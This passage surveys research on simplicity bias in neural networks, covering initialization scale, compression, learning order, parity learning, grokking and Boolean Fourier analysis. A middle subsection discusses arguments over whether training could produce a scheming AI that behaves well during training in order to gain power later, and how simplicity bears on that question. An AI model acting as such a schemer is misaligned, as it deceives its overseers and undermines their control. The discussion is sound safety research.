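If trained networks inherit their bias from random weights, then changing the bias of the random networks should change what the trained ones learn. This is hard to test with ReLU networks, because their prior hardly depends on the size of the random weights. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025, first circulated in 2023), Mingard, Rees and colleagues used tanh units instead. The tanh function is almost linear near zero but levels off at −1 and 1. With large weights, it behaves nearly like a step function, and after several layers similar inputs can produce unrelated outputs.

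One study used networks with ten layers of 40 units on functions of seven bits and drew the initial weights from normal distributions with standard deviations from 1 to 8. Larger initial weights weakened the bias toward functions with low Lempel-Ziv complexity. The researchers then trained the networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until the networks made no errors on them, and tested them on the other 64. They repeated this from 1,000 random starts.

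| | Initial standard deviation 1 | Initial standard deviation 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Random networks: total probability at each level of complexity | Nearly equal | Concentrated on complex functions |
| Trained networks: functions found, compared with the target | Most common one usually simpler | Typically more complex |
| Test error on simple targets | Low | Much higher |
| Test error on very complex targets | High | High |

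With a standard deviation of 8, the simplest functions are still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. But each of them comes up only about once in 3 × 10¹³ draws, and complex functions are so numerous that they still make up most of the draws. A network can therefore satisfy the premise about random weights and still learn functions with long descriptions.

Mingard and colleagues also predicted how complex the trained networks' functions would be without training any networks. A function that is wrong on a share ε of all inputs has a probability of about (1 − ε)ᵐ of fitting m random training examples. A function that is wrong on 10% of inputs fits 20 examples 12% of the time, while one that is wrong on half fits them about once in a million times. For each level of complexity, they calculated this probability for the most accurate functions and multiplied it by the level's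 total prior probability. The result matched the main features of the distributions after training, for both weight scales and several targets.

The calculation predicts the difference between the two scales without including any training. This addresses the possibility that the poor results come from SGD having trouble starting from large initial weights, which change the starting point of training as well as the prior. Because the experiment measures Lempel-Ziv complexity before and after training, it is also the most direct evidence that trained networks keep a bias toward short descriptions, at least for functions of seven bits.

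On MNIST and CIFAR-10, test error also rose with the initial standard deviation and with depth. For these datasets, the researchers again used the sensitivity-based measure and could not calculate a full prediction. They do not rule out that SGD adds useful biases of its own, and suspect it does so by learning new features.

### Initial scale and the training recipe

The initial scale of the weights affected the final network in the tanh experiments, but according to Das and colleagues, whether it does so depends on how the network is trained. They multiplied the initial weights of a ResNet-9 network by factors from 0.1 to 2.5 and trained it on CIFAR-10, with ten random starts for each setting. With SGD, a low learning rate of 0.001 and batches of 128 images, average test accuracy fell from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest, while training accuracy was above 99.5% at every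 scale. Extending training from 300 to 5,000 passes through the data barely changed the gap in test accuracy.

Other training recipes reduced the gap or removed it:

| Training recipe, batches of 128 | Largest gap in average test accuracy between initial scales (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| SGD, learning rate 0.001 | 26.5 |
| SGD, learning rate 0.01 | 23.8 |
| SGD, learning rate 0.1 | 8.1 |
| AdamW, learning rate 0.001 | 4.7 |
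| Adam, learning rate 0.001 | 4.3 |
| Muon, learning rate 0.001 | 4.0 |
| SGD, learning rate 0.01, strong penalty on large weights | 0.3 |
| Tuned SGD with momentum, weight decay and altered copies of the images | 0.0 |

The tuned recipe was also the most accurate, at 94.2%. Das and colleagues attribute the pattern to the total regularization accumulated during training. For plain SGD, they measure this as the sum of the squared learning rates over all steps, divided by the batch size. Raising the learning rate tenfold therefore speeds up forgetting by a factor of 100. Increasing the batch size from 16 to 128 slows it by a factor of 64 for the same number of passes, because there are also one-eighth as many steps.

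Unlike in the tanh networks, a weaker simplicity bias at the start probably does not explain the 26.5 points. These ResNets use batch normalization, which rescales the values in each layer to a standard size, so multiplying all the weights before it by 10 has practically no effect on the output. Random networks at every initial scale should therefore label images in nearly the same ways, and the prior over functions should hardly change.

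The initial scale does affect how fast the weights change direction. In a layer followed by batch normalization, larger weights have smaller gradients, and a step of a given size also changes them proportionally less. Raising the scale from 0.1 to 2.5 therefore makes the relative effect of an SGD step 25², or 625, times smaller, at least at first. With Adam, whose steps hardly depend on the size of the gradient, the factor is only about 25. This may largely explain why Adam depends less on the initial scale.

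If this reading is right, the experiment is evidence against the premise that training follows the prior. The prior, the architecture and the data are nearly the same at all scales, and the networks fit the training images almost perfectly, yet SGD reaches functions that differ greatly in accuracy. The close match that Mingard and colleagues found with SGD on MNIST would then depend on the training settings and might not hold under different ones.

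Das and colleagues reported accuracy, the size of the weights, and the time needed to fit the training data, but they did not measure how simple the learned functions were. The networks with 58.6% accuracy may have computed more complex functions than the others, but the experiment does not establish this. A gap of zero also does not mean that the tuned recipe erased the simplicity bias. Training could lead every starting point to equally simple functions, in which case the initial scale would not matter and the final bias could be stronger than the original one.

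### Compression and the amount of data

Marty and colleagues approach trained networks without going through the prior. In their two-part account of learning, the expected cost of using a rule p to encode the labels of N examples is

L(p) + N · H(p),

where L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the rule and H(p) is the average number of bits per label that the rule leaves uncertain. Only the second term grows with N.

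As an example with invented numbers, suppose a digit's colour predicts its label correctly 85% of the time. The colour rule takes 100 bits to describe and leaves about 0.6 bits per label to encode. The digit's shape predicts the label correctly 97% of the time, so the shape rule leaves only about 0.2 bits per label, but it takes 2,000 bits to describe.

| Training examples | Colour rule (bits) | Shape rule (bits) | Shorter |
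|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 700 | 2,200 | Colour |
| 4,750 | 2,950 | 2,950 | Tie |
| 20,000 | 12,100 | 6,000 | Shape |

The switch comes at (2,000 − 100)/(0.6 − 0.2) = 4,750 examples. If the colour is less reliable and leaves 0.8 bits per label, the switch comes earlier, at about 3,170. If the shape rule takes 4,000 bits, it comes later, at 9,750.

To test such predictions, Marty and colleagues built images of handwritten digits in which several features indicate whether the digit is below or above 5. In one test, a colour was easy to use but less reliable than the shape. Networks relied on the colour when trained on few images and on the shape when trained on more. In the other test, a small watermark at the edge of the image predicted the label better than the shape did, but using it meant memorizing many random patterns. Networks relied on the shape at intermediate amounts of data and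 on the watermark when there was more.

More data therefore helped networks ignore the unreliable colour, but beyond some point it led them to rely on watermarks that might be missing or different in new images. The researchers estimated the description length for each rule separately, predicted where the switch would come, and compared this with the point where shuffling one feature began to hurt accuracy more than shuffling the other. The correlation between predicted and observed switching points was 0.976 across all the versions they tried. The formula predicts a sudden switch, but the networks switched gradually, probably because a network can use two features at once.

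The way L(p) was estimated limits what this shows about short descriptions. Marty and colleagues trained networks on larger and larger data sets in which only one feature was informative, then added up the extra bits that the networks needed to encode new labels before they had learned the rule. A rule is simple by this measure if a network can learn it from few examples, so it is less surprising that networks use the feature with the simpler rule when examples are few. The prediction is still a real test because the values of L(p) came from separate data sets, but it supports a bias toward rules that networks learn from little data, and those rules need not have short programs.

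This measure could also explain why Shah and colleagues' networks kept using the 95% reliable linear feature, even though switching to a 7-slab would have saved about 4,000 bits. If a network could only guess on the first 4,000 examples before it began to learn the slab, those guesses would use up the saving. Nobody seems to have measured how many examples a network needs to learn a 7-slab, but training networks on slabs alone with data sets of different sizes would show this.

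### An argument about scheming

Description length also plays a part in a debate about the goals of advanced AI systems. Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) examines whether training could produce a scheming model, one that behaves well during training because this helps it gain power later. One argument that it could is that almost any long-term goal could give a model a reason to behave well in training, so training could settle on the simplest of these goals, which may be simpler than the goal the developers intend. Carlsmith takes the argument seriously but thinks the difference in simplicity is probably small, and that a scheming model also has to do extra reasoning.

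In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024) reject the idea that a network has a separate slot for its goal, which training could fill with one goal as easily as another. They also point out that if counting the possible outcomes were enough to predict the result of training, we would expect networks always to overfit, since most functions that fit the training data generalize badly.

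The argument about simple goals requires "simplicity" to mean the number of extra bits needed to specify a goal in the weights of a network that already has a detailed model of the world. The length of a goal's description in English or in a programming language is relevant only if it correlates with that number. Experiments on linear pieces, function frequency or sensitivity do not measure it.

The comparison of SGD with random sampling is more relevant, because the argument depends on training favouring whatever has a short description in the network's own language. But Mingard and colleagues identified a function by its labels on 100 test images, so a scheming model and an honest one that gave the same answers on those images would have counted as the same function. SGD and random sampling also agreed only to within about a factor of ten, or 3.3 bits. A small difference in simplicity between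 the goals might amount to no more than a few bits, in which case the experiment is too coarse to show which goal training would favour. The results of Das and colleagues suggest that the answer could also change with the learning rate.

In the formula of Marty and colleagues, if two goals lead to identical behaviour in training, each label takes the same number of bits to encode under either goal. The formula therefore favours the goal with the shorter description, however small the difference and regardless of the amount of data. Their experiments did not test this case, because the competing features always differed in how well they predicted the label.

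## Being learned early

The claim that networks learn simple features first is circular unless simplicity is measured independently of the order of learning. The experiments with sine waves use frequency as the measure. In linear networks, the strength of a mode also predicts the order, although strength is not obviously a kind of simplicity. Other researchers have measured the complexity of the network's function during training, or compared the network with simpler models trained separately.

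### Patterns before random labels

In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) trained 100 fully connected networks from different random starts, each for a single pass through the data. The networks classified some examples correctly almost every time and others almost never. When random noise replaced the images, examples differed in how often they were classified correctly by no more than chance would produce. Calling the first group "easy" is circular, but the result shows that the order of learning depends on the data and not just on the random start.

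Arpit and colleagues used the critical sample ratio as an independent measure. This is the share of data points whose predicted label changes somewhere within a tiny distance, 0.3 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. It is a form of sensitivity, and a high ratio means that decision boundaries pass close to many data points. They gave random labels to between 20% and 80% of the training images in MNIST and CIFAR-10. Accuracy on held-out images peaked before the networks had fitted most of the training labels. The ratio rose sharply as the networks went on to fit the random labels.

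The ratio has to rise at that point, because similar images now need different labels. The order is informative because the definition doesn't force a network to fit the true labels first. But true labels also have an advantage in numbers, since thousands of pictures of the digit 3 push the weights in similar directions, while each random label pushes them in its own direction. A network might therefore learn a complicated pattern that many examples share before a simple one that few examples share, and this experiment does not compare the two.

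### How much a linear classifier explains

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, compared networks with linear classifiers. Let Y be the label, F the network's prediction and L the linear classifier's prediction. The mutual information I(F; Y) is the number of bits that F provides about Y, and I(F; Y | L) is the number it still provides to someone who already knows L. The difference,

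μ = I(F; Y) − I(F; Y | L),

is the part of the network's success that the linear classifier explains.

For example, if two classifiers are each right on 80% of images in a task with two equally common classes, each provides 0.28 bits of information about the label. If they make their mistakes on the same images, the second adds nothing to the first, and μ is 100% of the network's information. If their mistakes are independent, the second adds 0.18 bits, and μ is 34%.

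Nakkiran and colleagues trained networks with SGD on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and synthetic data, and examined each network when it became as accurate as a linear classifier. On a task that separates the first five CIFAR-10 classes from the last five, the linear classifier explained 80% of the network's information about the labels at that point. A random classifier with the same information about the labels explained 31%. But several linear classifiers performed equally well on this task, and the researchers chose the one that best matched the network. They did not choose the random classifier this way, so part of the gap may come from the selection.

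Nakkiran and colleagues point out that even in this early phase, when the network agrees closely with a linear classifier, its boundary may be very complex, for example in regions with no data.

They also report that networks retain the linear part, because μ stays near I(L; Y) until the end of training. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because μ would be near I(L; Y) for any accurate network, even one that had discarded the linear rule completely. By symmetry, μ also equals I(L; Y) − I(L; Y | F). If a network is almost always right, its prediction F leaves almost nothing for L to add, so the second term is close to zero.

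In a further experiment, Nakkiran and colleagues compared an 18-layer network with separately trained convolutional networks of two, four and six layers. The smaller networks accounted for the 18-layer network's early gains but not its later ones. The shallowest stopped accounting for gains first, although the stages overlapped. They acknowledge that the right measure of complexity is unclear and may depend on the data, the architecture and even the initial weights. A measure adjusted to all three would come close to defining "simple" as "learned first".

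### Low-order statistics first

Another approach is to rank the statistics of the data that a network might use, rather than measure the function it learns. First-order statistics are averages, such as the mean brightness of each pixel in pictures of cars. Second-order statistics describe how pairs of pixels vary together, and higher orders involve three or more pixels. *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt, 2022) proposed that networks learn to use lower-order statistics before higher-order ones.

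To test this, they used three imitations of the CIFAR-10 training set. One kept only the mean and covariance of each class and was otherwise random. The other two came from image generators and also captured higher-order statistics, one more accurately than the other. They trained ResNet-18 networks from the same initial weights on the real images and on each imitation, then tested all the networks on real images. The network trained on means and covariances matched the one trained on real images for about 50 steps. Those trained on the generated images matched it for about 1,000 and 2,000 steps.

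The first comparison is the easiest to interpret because the imitation contains no class information beyond second order. The ranking of the two generators is less independent of the result. Refinetti and colleagues judged one generator to be closer to CIFAR-10 partly because a network trained on its images was more accurate on real images at the end of training, and such a network would also be expected to keep pace for longer.

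During training, a function can come to depend on higher-order statistics of the data while staying equally simple by another measure, the number of linear pieces in its boundary. Refinetti and colleagues trained a single unit, whose boundary is always one straight line, on two rectangular clouds of points. The line's direction depended at first on the difference between the class means, then also on the covariances, and finally on higher-order statistics as well.

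In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues reversed the design by training on real images and testing on artificial ones. They altered pictures of one class, such as aeroplanes, as little as possible to give them the means and covariances of another, such as birds. After about 1,000 training steps, one type of network assigned over 40% of these pictures to the new class, compared with the 10% expected by chance. They also generated images that matched real classes only in their low-order statistics. Accuracy peaked earlier, and at a lower level, on images that matched only in first-order statistics than on images that also matched in second-order statistics.

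Later in training, the networks lost this ability on most data sets, and accuracy on the artificial images often ended below chance. This is consistent with Nakkiran and colleagues' finding that μ stays high. An image classifier that has learned to recognize wings and wheels will still be right on most real pictures that a linear rule gets right, but it will fail on artificial images without wings or wheels. A high μ therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the network still uses the early rule.

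For text, the corresponding statistics are the frequencies of single tokens, pairs of tokens and longer sequences. Belrose and colleagues tested saved versions of the Pythia language models, with 14 million to 12 billion weights, on random text generated from such frequencies. The models' loss reached its first low point earlier on text generated from single-token frequencies than on text generated from pair frequencies. The loss then rose until about training step 1,000. In the larger models it later fell again, apparently because they had learned to pick up a text's statistics while processing it.

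### Availability and predictivity

Studies of shortcuts distinguish a feature's predictivity, which is how often it gives the right label, from its availability, which is how easily a given network can extract it. If "easily" just means "soon", it is circular to say that networks learn more available features first. Availability therefore also needs a measure that doesn't depend on when the feature is learned.

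In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) measured how easily features could be read from a network before training. They passed images through networks with random weights and trained linear classifiers on the upper layers to identify the pictured object's colour, shape and texture. Colour was easiest to read, followed by shape and then texture. They then trained networks on images in which two of these features always agreed with the label. Colour dominated shape in the trained networks' representations, and shape dominated texture. In some layers, the dominated feature became harder to read than before training, although it predicted the label perfectly.

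This measure is taken before any learning, so the result could have turned out otherwise. However, the evidence is only that two rankings of three features match, which would happen by chance one time in six. The order was the same in AlexNet and ResNet-50, which makes a coincidence less likely.

A second experiment used 32-bit strings. The first half contained a feature that a linear rule could extract, and the second half contained one that required computing an XOR. The XOR feature matched the label 90% of the time, but the network relied more on the linear feature even when that feature matched only 80% of the time. The network could learn the XOR feature from the same number of examples, and did so when the linear feature was less predictive. However, with only 256 training examples, the preference also fits the compression account of Marty and colleagues, in which a learner switches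 to the more reliable rule once it has enough data.

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) varied the availability and predictivity of features separately. Each example had a core feature, which gave the right label 90% of the time, and a less reliable shortcut. Each feature moved the input along its own random direction in a 100-dimensional space. Enlarging a feature's contribution made it more available without changing its predictivity. When the shortcut was right 85% of the time and its contribution was 64 times as large as the core feature's, networks relied on the shortcut more than the best possible classifier would. This bias was larger in deeper networks.

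Linear networks showed almost no bias toward more available features. Amplifying a feature makes gradient descent learn it sooner in a linear model too, but a fully trained linear model can compensate with a smaller weight. A feature can therefore be learned first without dominating the final function. Hermann and colleagues proved that a wide network with one hidden ReLU layer is biased toward the more available of two equally predictive features. Their proof uses an approximation of the network's kernel. In their calculation, the first eight derivatives of the effect are zero and the ninth is not, so the theorem gives the direction of the bias but little idea of its size.

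Amplifying a feature does not make it simpler as measured by the number of linear pieces, since both features still need only one. Availability is therefore broader than simplicity. In pictures of a coloured circle and a coloured square, size alone could make a colour more available. A ResNet-18 favoured the circle's colour when the circle was four times as large, even when that colour was the less reliable guide to the label.

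Hermann and colleagues found that networks relied on the background in photographs of birds more than its predictivity justified, and concluded that the background must be more available. On its own, this inference is nearly circular, because availability here is whatever part of the reliance predictivity doesn't explain. They then removed patches or colour from the backgrounds, and accuracy improved on birds shown against the wrong background, which gives the explanation independent support.

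A measurement may not separate a shortcut's availability from how predictive it is, even when the data are designed to separate them. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), measured availability rose when the shortcut became more predictive. The measure could also miss a shortcut that the network learned later than another one.

Availability also depends on the training budget. Paren used parities of about half the bits in a string of d bits, so that d ranks the features before any training. With 8,000 examples, fully connected networks reliably learned parities up to d = 16, and with ten times as many examples up to d = 22. For transformers, more examples could make the same feature harder to learn. The table gives results for d = 18, first with 10,000 training steps and then with the number of steps in proportion to the number of examples:

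| Training examples | Fixed steps: training accuracy | Fixed steps: test accuracy | Proportional steps: training accuracy | Proportional steps: test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 99.3% | 53.7% | 81.7% | 49.4% |
| 8,000 | 88.9% | 75.7% | 86.7% | 70.5% |
| 80,000 | 50.6% | 50.1% | 100% | 100% |

With 2,400 examples, the transformer had memorized the training set after 10,000 steps. With 80,000 examples, it had learned nothing after 10,000 steps but had learned the rule perfectly after 100,000. A ranking of features by availability would therefore have to specify the architecture, the amount of data and the length of training.

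Paren also found that wrong labels hurt transformers relatively less than they hurt fully connected networks, while larger parities hurt transformers relatively more. The architecture may not be the only cause, because the transformers had about 35 times as many weights and the two kinds of network used different learning rates and regularization.

### Complexity and order as separate influences

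Networks usually learn complex features late, so the way a network treats these features could be due to either their complexity or when they were learned. Lampinen and colleagues, in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), trained models to output several features of the same input, so that every feature was necessary. Even after the models had learned all of them, some features had much more influence on the internal representations than others. A feature's influence depended on both its complexity and the order of learning, as well as on how common it was in the data and its position in the output.

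Teaching the hard feature first can separate the effect of complexity from the effect of learning order. According to *Representation biases* (2025), which follows up this work, this narrowed the gap between the easy and the hard feature, but order did not fully explain it. One possible reason is that the natural representations of a linear feature are all equivalent up to a linear transformation, while a nonlinear feature may have several that are not.

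These results concern how strongly a feature shapes the middle layers. The models computed every feature correctly, so their outputs used even the features that were weakly represented there. The results are therefore not evidence of which feature a network prefers when either one would be enough to solve the task.

### From plateau to plateau

Loss curves often stay flat for a long time, drop suddenly and flatten again. Zhang, Saxe and Latham proposed in 2026 that a single mechanism produces this pattern in many architectures. In their account, training moves from one saddle point to the next and adds one unit of structure each time. A saddle point is a setting of the weights where the gradient is zero but the loss can still fall in some direction.

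Symmetries of the network create these points. If all the weights into and out of a ReLU unit are zero, their gradients are also zero, because the gradient for the weights on each side is proportional to the weights on the other. Two units with identical weights receive identical gradients. In both cases, the network behaves like a smaller one, and exact gradient descent would keep it that way.

Small random weights place the network near such a configuration but not exactly on it. The network first approaches the best solution available with one unit of structure, and the loss levels off. Meanwhile, tiny differences between the remaining weights grow until another unit starts to contribute, and the loss drops again. The unit depends on the architecture:

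- **Linear networks** add one rank at a time, as in Saxe and colleagues' analysis of singular modes.
- **ReLU networks** add one kink, a place where the slope of the function changes.
- **Convolutional networks** add one kernel, the small filter that such a network slides across an image.
- **Attention models** add one attention head, a component that collects information from other positions.

This proposal avoids the circularity because one can count the units a function needs without training a network on it. But "simple" then means "expressible with few units of this architecture", so how functions rank by simplicity can depend on the architecture.

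In *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, Rawal and DeWeese (2026) calculated how long the first plateau lasts in deep networks with smooth activation functions. The time depends on how many layers start with small weights, so the number of units does not determine the length of a plateau. If two layers start with small weights of size ε, the time grows like ln(1/ε). With r such layers, where r is at least 3, it grows like 1/ε^(r−2). Reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 roughly doubles the time with two such layers, multiplies it by 10 with three and by 100 with four. Layers that start with weights of ordinary size affect only the constant factor.

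Rawal and DeWeese also found that, during the first escape, a network with a single output learns one direction of the input that mixes all the features of the target, rather than learning the features one by one. The target and the data fix the proportions of the mix in advance. This is compatible with the network adding one unit of structure at a time, but a unit of the network's structure need not correspond to one feature of the task. The theory requires some linear correlation between the inputs and the target, so it does not cover parity, which has none.

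### Short rules that networks learn late

You can specify a sparse parity just by naming the k relevant bits out of n, but networks take a long time to learn it. Barak and others showed in 2022 that standard networks can learn sparse parities in a number of steps that grows like a power of n, with an exponent that rises with k. Accuracy stays at chance for most of these steps and then jumps.

The gradient shows why. If each bit is 1 or −1, the parity y is the product of the k relevant bits. For a ReLU unit, the gradient of the weight on bit xᵢ depends on the average of y · xᵢ over the examples that activate the unit. This product has k − 1 bits if xᵢ is relevant, because xᵢ appears twice and cancels out, and k + 1 bits if xᵢ is irrelevant. For a unit that adds up all the inputs, the average is about n^(−(k−1)/2) in size for a relevant bit and n^(−(k+1)/2) for an irrelevant one, ignoring constants.

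With n = 100 and k = 4, the average is 0.001 for a relevant bit and 0.00001 for an irrelevant one. An average over N examples has a random error of about 1/√N, so detecting an average of 0.001 takes about a million examples. Barak and others call the difference between the two averages a Fourier gap. Training slowly amplifies this gap while the loss hardly changes.

For parities of four bits, the notions of simplicity then compare as follows:

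| Length of the string | Bits needed to name the four relevant positions | Average sensitivity | Rough number of examples before the signal is visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 4 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 22 | 4 | 1 million |
| 1,000 | 35 | 4 | 1 billion |

The values in the last column depend on how many possible sets of positions the gradient has to distinguish, because the parity of any wrong set is uncorrelated with the parity of the right one. Neither description length nor average sensitivity comes close to predicting these values.

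Singh, De Llanza and Buckley (2026), in *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories*, distinguish what a network needs to represent a function from what it needs to find it. If the relevant bits are given, a network needs only about k units, however long the string is. To find those bits, it needs enough units and examples that the effective number of different units times the number of examples reaches about n^(k−1), ignoring logarithms. Having more distinct units can therefore make up for having fewer examples. The result holds for an idealized learner that receives noisy gradients and cannot change its first layer until it detects a signal, so it does not directly give the training time of an ordinary network.

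Some functions contain a parity and are nevertheless much easier to learn. An example is

f(x) = x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃.

In the function x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, the first term gives the weight on x₁ a strong gradient from the start. Once the units respond to x₁, the term x₁x₂ gives the weight on x₂ a clear gradient, and the last term then does the same for x₃. Abbe and others called this structure the staircase property in papers from 2021 and 2022. A function has the basic version of the property if its terms can be ordered so that each introduces at most one new variable. "The merged-staircase property" (2022) describes this condition as necessary and nearly sufficient for SGD to learn functions of a few input variables with two-layer networks.

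The function x₁x₂x₃ has a shorter formula than f, but a network learns it more slowly because it has to find all three variables without the intermediate steps that f's additional terms provide. Ranking the two functions by how early they are learned would therefore give the opposite order from ranking them by formula length.

Grokking presents a different conflict between being learned early and having a short description, because the network memorizes the training answers before it learns the shorter rule. Power and others, who introduced the term in 2022, trained small transformers on part of the table for operations such as division modulo 97. In one case, the network fitted the training examples within 1,000 steps but needed close to a million to answer the remaining ones correctly. Half of that table has about 4,700 entries, and listing their answers takes about 31,000 bits, while the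 rule fits on one line.

Weight decay could partly explain the late switch from the memorized table to the general rule. The rule may need smaller weights than the table, so the penalty can keep pushing the network toward the rule after the training error reaches zero. In that case, the switch results from explicit regularization and does not show which of the functions that fit the training data gradient descent would reach on its own.

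The early part of grokking also seems to reverse Arpit and colleagues' result, in which networks learned patterns before memorizing random labels. A difference between the tasks could explain this. In photographs, averages and pairwise statistics are informative about the class, so a network can improve by learning one rough pattern after another. In division modulo 97, either number alone gives almost no information about the answer, so, as with parity, a network gains little from learning part of the rule. Memorizing an example, however, lowers the training loss immediately.

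## How the notions are related mathematically

Networks learn some functions with short formulas later than others with longer formulas, so at least some notions of simplicity must conflict. For functions of bits, one can compute most of the measures exactly and prove which ones must agree.

### Writing a function as a sum of parities

The calculations are easiest when each bit is 1 or −1, so that the parity of a set of bits is their product. As O'Donnell (2012) shows in *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, every function of n bits equals exactly one weighted sum of parities, its Fourier expansion. For the majority of three bits, the expansion is

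½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃.

Since the formula treats all three bits alike, four cases are enough to check it:

| Number of −1s | x₁ + x₂ + x₃ | x₁x₂x₃ | Half the difference | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | −3 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so their product averages zero. The squared coefficients of any function therefore add up to the average of its squared output, which is 1 if the output is always 1 or −1. In that case, each squared coefficient is the share of the function's weight on the corresponding parity. Three-bit majority has three quarters of its weight on single bits and one quarter on the three-bit parity.

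### Average sensitivity equals average degree

The degree of a parity is the number of bits in it, and it plays the role of frequency. Write c(S) for the coefficient of the parity of the set S. Flipping bit i reverses every parity that includes the bit and leaves the others alone. Half the change in the output is therefore the sum of the terms that include bit i. This sum is 1 or −1 if the flip changes the output, and 0 if it doesn't, so the average of its square is the probability that the flip matters. By the rule for squared coefficients, that average is also the sum of c(S)² over all sets S that include bit i. Adding up over all the bits counts each c(S)² once for every bit in S:

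average sensitivity = Σ |S| · c(S)².

The right-hand side is the average degree, weighted by the squared coefficients. For the majority of three bits it is ¾ · 1 + ¼ · 3 = 1.5, which matches the result of counting flips. Low average sensitivity and low average frequency are therefore the same notion on uniformly random bits, so an experiment that finds both has found a single property.

The identity concerns an average, so a function can have low average sensitivity and contain high-degree parities. For example, the AND of seven bits has an average sensitivity of 0.11, but all 128 parities appear in its expansion. The constant term has 97% of the weight, and each of the other coefficients has magnitude 1/64.

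O'Donnell also gives a lower bound that helps separate low sensitivity from imbalance. If a function returns its rarer output on a share α of the inputs, its average sensitivity is at least 2α log₂(1/α). This bound is 1 for a balanced function, 0.75 if α is 1/8, and 0.11 if α is 1/128. A function that returns a single input bit, an AND of three bits, and an AND of seven bits attain these three values, respectively. So a balanced function cannot have an average sensitivity of 0.8, but a function that returns the same output on seven eighths of its inputs can.

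The expansion also explains why sensitivity to noise on all the bits at once can rank functions differently from sensitivity to single flips. Peters and colleagues use an upper limit on the effect of noise: if each bit flips with probability p, the output changes with probability at most p times the average sensitivity. With p = 10%, this limit is close to the true value for the parity of three bits, but for the majority of 101 bits it is 80%, about four times the true value. Majority has 64% of its weight on single bits and the rest in a long tail of higher degrees. The tail raises the average degree, but noise on all the bits already leaves high-degree parities almost uncorrelated with their original values, so raising their degree further barely changes the probability that the output changes.

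### Slopes and frequencies for continuous inputs

A similar identity holds for functions of real numbers. Take a function of one input z between 0 and 1 that repeats smoothly at the ends, and let a(k) be the amplitude of its wave of frequency k. Then

average squared slope = ½ Σ (2πk)² · a(k)².

The zigzag from the section on low frequency has a slope of 4 or −4 everywhere, so its average squared slope is 16. Its amplitudes are 8/(π²k²) for odd k, and the sum on the right is also 16. With several inputs, the squared length of the gradient replaces the squared slope. High frequencies count for more here than on bits. At the same amplitude, a wave with ten times the frequency contributes 100 times as much, while a parity of ten bits contributes only ten times as much as a single bit.

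The identity holds only for functions without jumps. A step function has zero slope everywhere except at the jump, but the sum over its waves is infinite.

Geometric complexity equals a weighted sum of frequencies only if the training inputs are also spread evenly over the whole interval. Suppose the function is sin(2πz) and all the data lie at z = ¼ and z = ¾, at the top and bottom of the wave. The average squared slope on the data is then zero, although the frequency of the function has not changed. The proof fails for unevenly spread inputs because the product of two different waves no longer averages to zero.

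For normally distributed inputs, *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* replaces the waves with Hermite polynomials, because products of different Hermite polynomials do average zero under that distribution. The average squared slope is then again an average degree, this time of polynomials. Each distribution needs its own family of functions, and nobody knows the right one for photographs or text.

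### Maximum sensitivity and degree

A function's Fourier degree is the degree of the largest parity in its expansion. For almost thirty years, it was an open problem whether a function of high degree must be very sensitive at some input. Huang (2019), in *Induced subgraphs of hypercubes and a proof of the Sensitivity Conjecture*, proved that the maximum sensitivity is at least the square root of the degree. Earlier work had shown that the maximum sensitivity is at most the square of the degree, so neither can be large while the other stays small.

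For the proof, let the largest parity in f have d bits, and fix all the other bits. Multiply f by this parity. Because f has a nonzero coefficient on the parity, the product has a nonzero average, so it takes one of its two values on more than half of the 2ᵈ inputs. Flipping any one of the d bits reverses the parity, so if the product stays the same after a flip, f must have changed.

It remains to show that in any set of more than half of the corners of a d-dimensional cube, some corner has at least √d neighbours in the set. Huang gives each edge of the cube a plus or minus sign so that the square of the matrix of signed edges is d times the identity. Half of the matrix's eigenvalues are then √d and half are −√d. Removing fewer than half of the corners leaves a smaller matrix with an eigenvalue of at least √d. Since its entries are all 0, 1 or −1, some row must have at least √d nonzero entries,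 one for each neighbour of that row's corner in the set.

The bound is the best possible. An example is the function of nine bits, in three groups of three, that is true exactly when every group contains at least one true bit. Its degree is 9, but for any input, at most three of the bits change the output when flipped alone.

Huang's theorem has little bearing on experiments with networks, because these usually estimate the average sensitivity over random inputs rather than the maximum. The AND of seven bits has the highest possible degree and maximum sensitivity, both 7, but only one of its 128 inputs has a sensitivity of 7.

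### From linear pieces to low sensitivity

A function with a single flat boundary has an average sensitivity of at most about 0.8√n. Swapping 1 and −1 in some of the inputs makes all the weights positive without changing the average sensitivity, and raising a bit can then never lower the output. O'Donnell shows that, for such a function, the probability that flipping bit i changes the output equals the coefficient of xᵢ in the function's Fourier expansion. The average sensitivity is therefore the sum of these coefficients, which is the average of f(x) · (x₁ + … + xₙ). This is at most the average absolute value of x₁ + … + xₙ, which is about √(2n/π). The majority function reaches this bound when n is odd.

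Most linear threshold functions come within a constant factor of the limit. In *Fourier Entropy-Influence Conjecture for Random Linear Threshold Functions*, Chakraborty, Karmalkar and colleagues (2019) prove that the average sensitivity of a linear threshold function with normally distributed weights is very likely of order √n.

The bound extends to several linear pieces along one direction. Flipping a bit can change the output only if it moves the weighted sum across a cut-off, so the average sensitivity with m cut-offs is at most m times the bound for one. With 10,000 bits and six cut-offs, the number a 7-slab needs, the average sensitivity is at most about 480, compared with 5,000 for a typical random function. Once m exceeds about 1.25√n, the bound is larger than n, the maximum possible sensitivity, and so excludes nothing.

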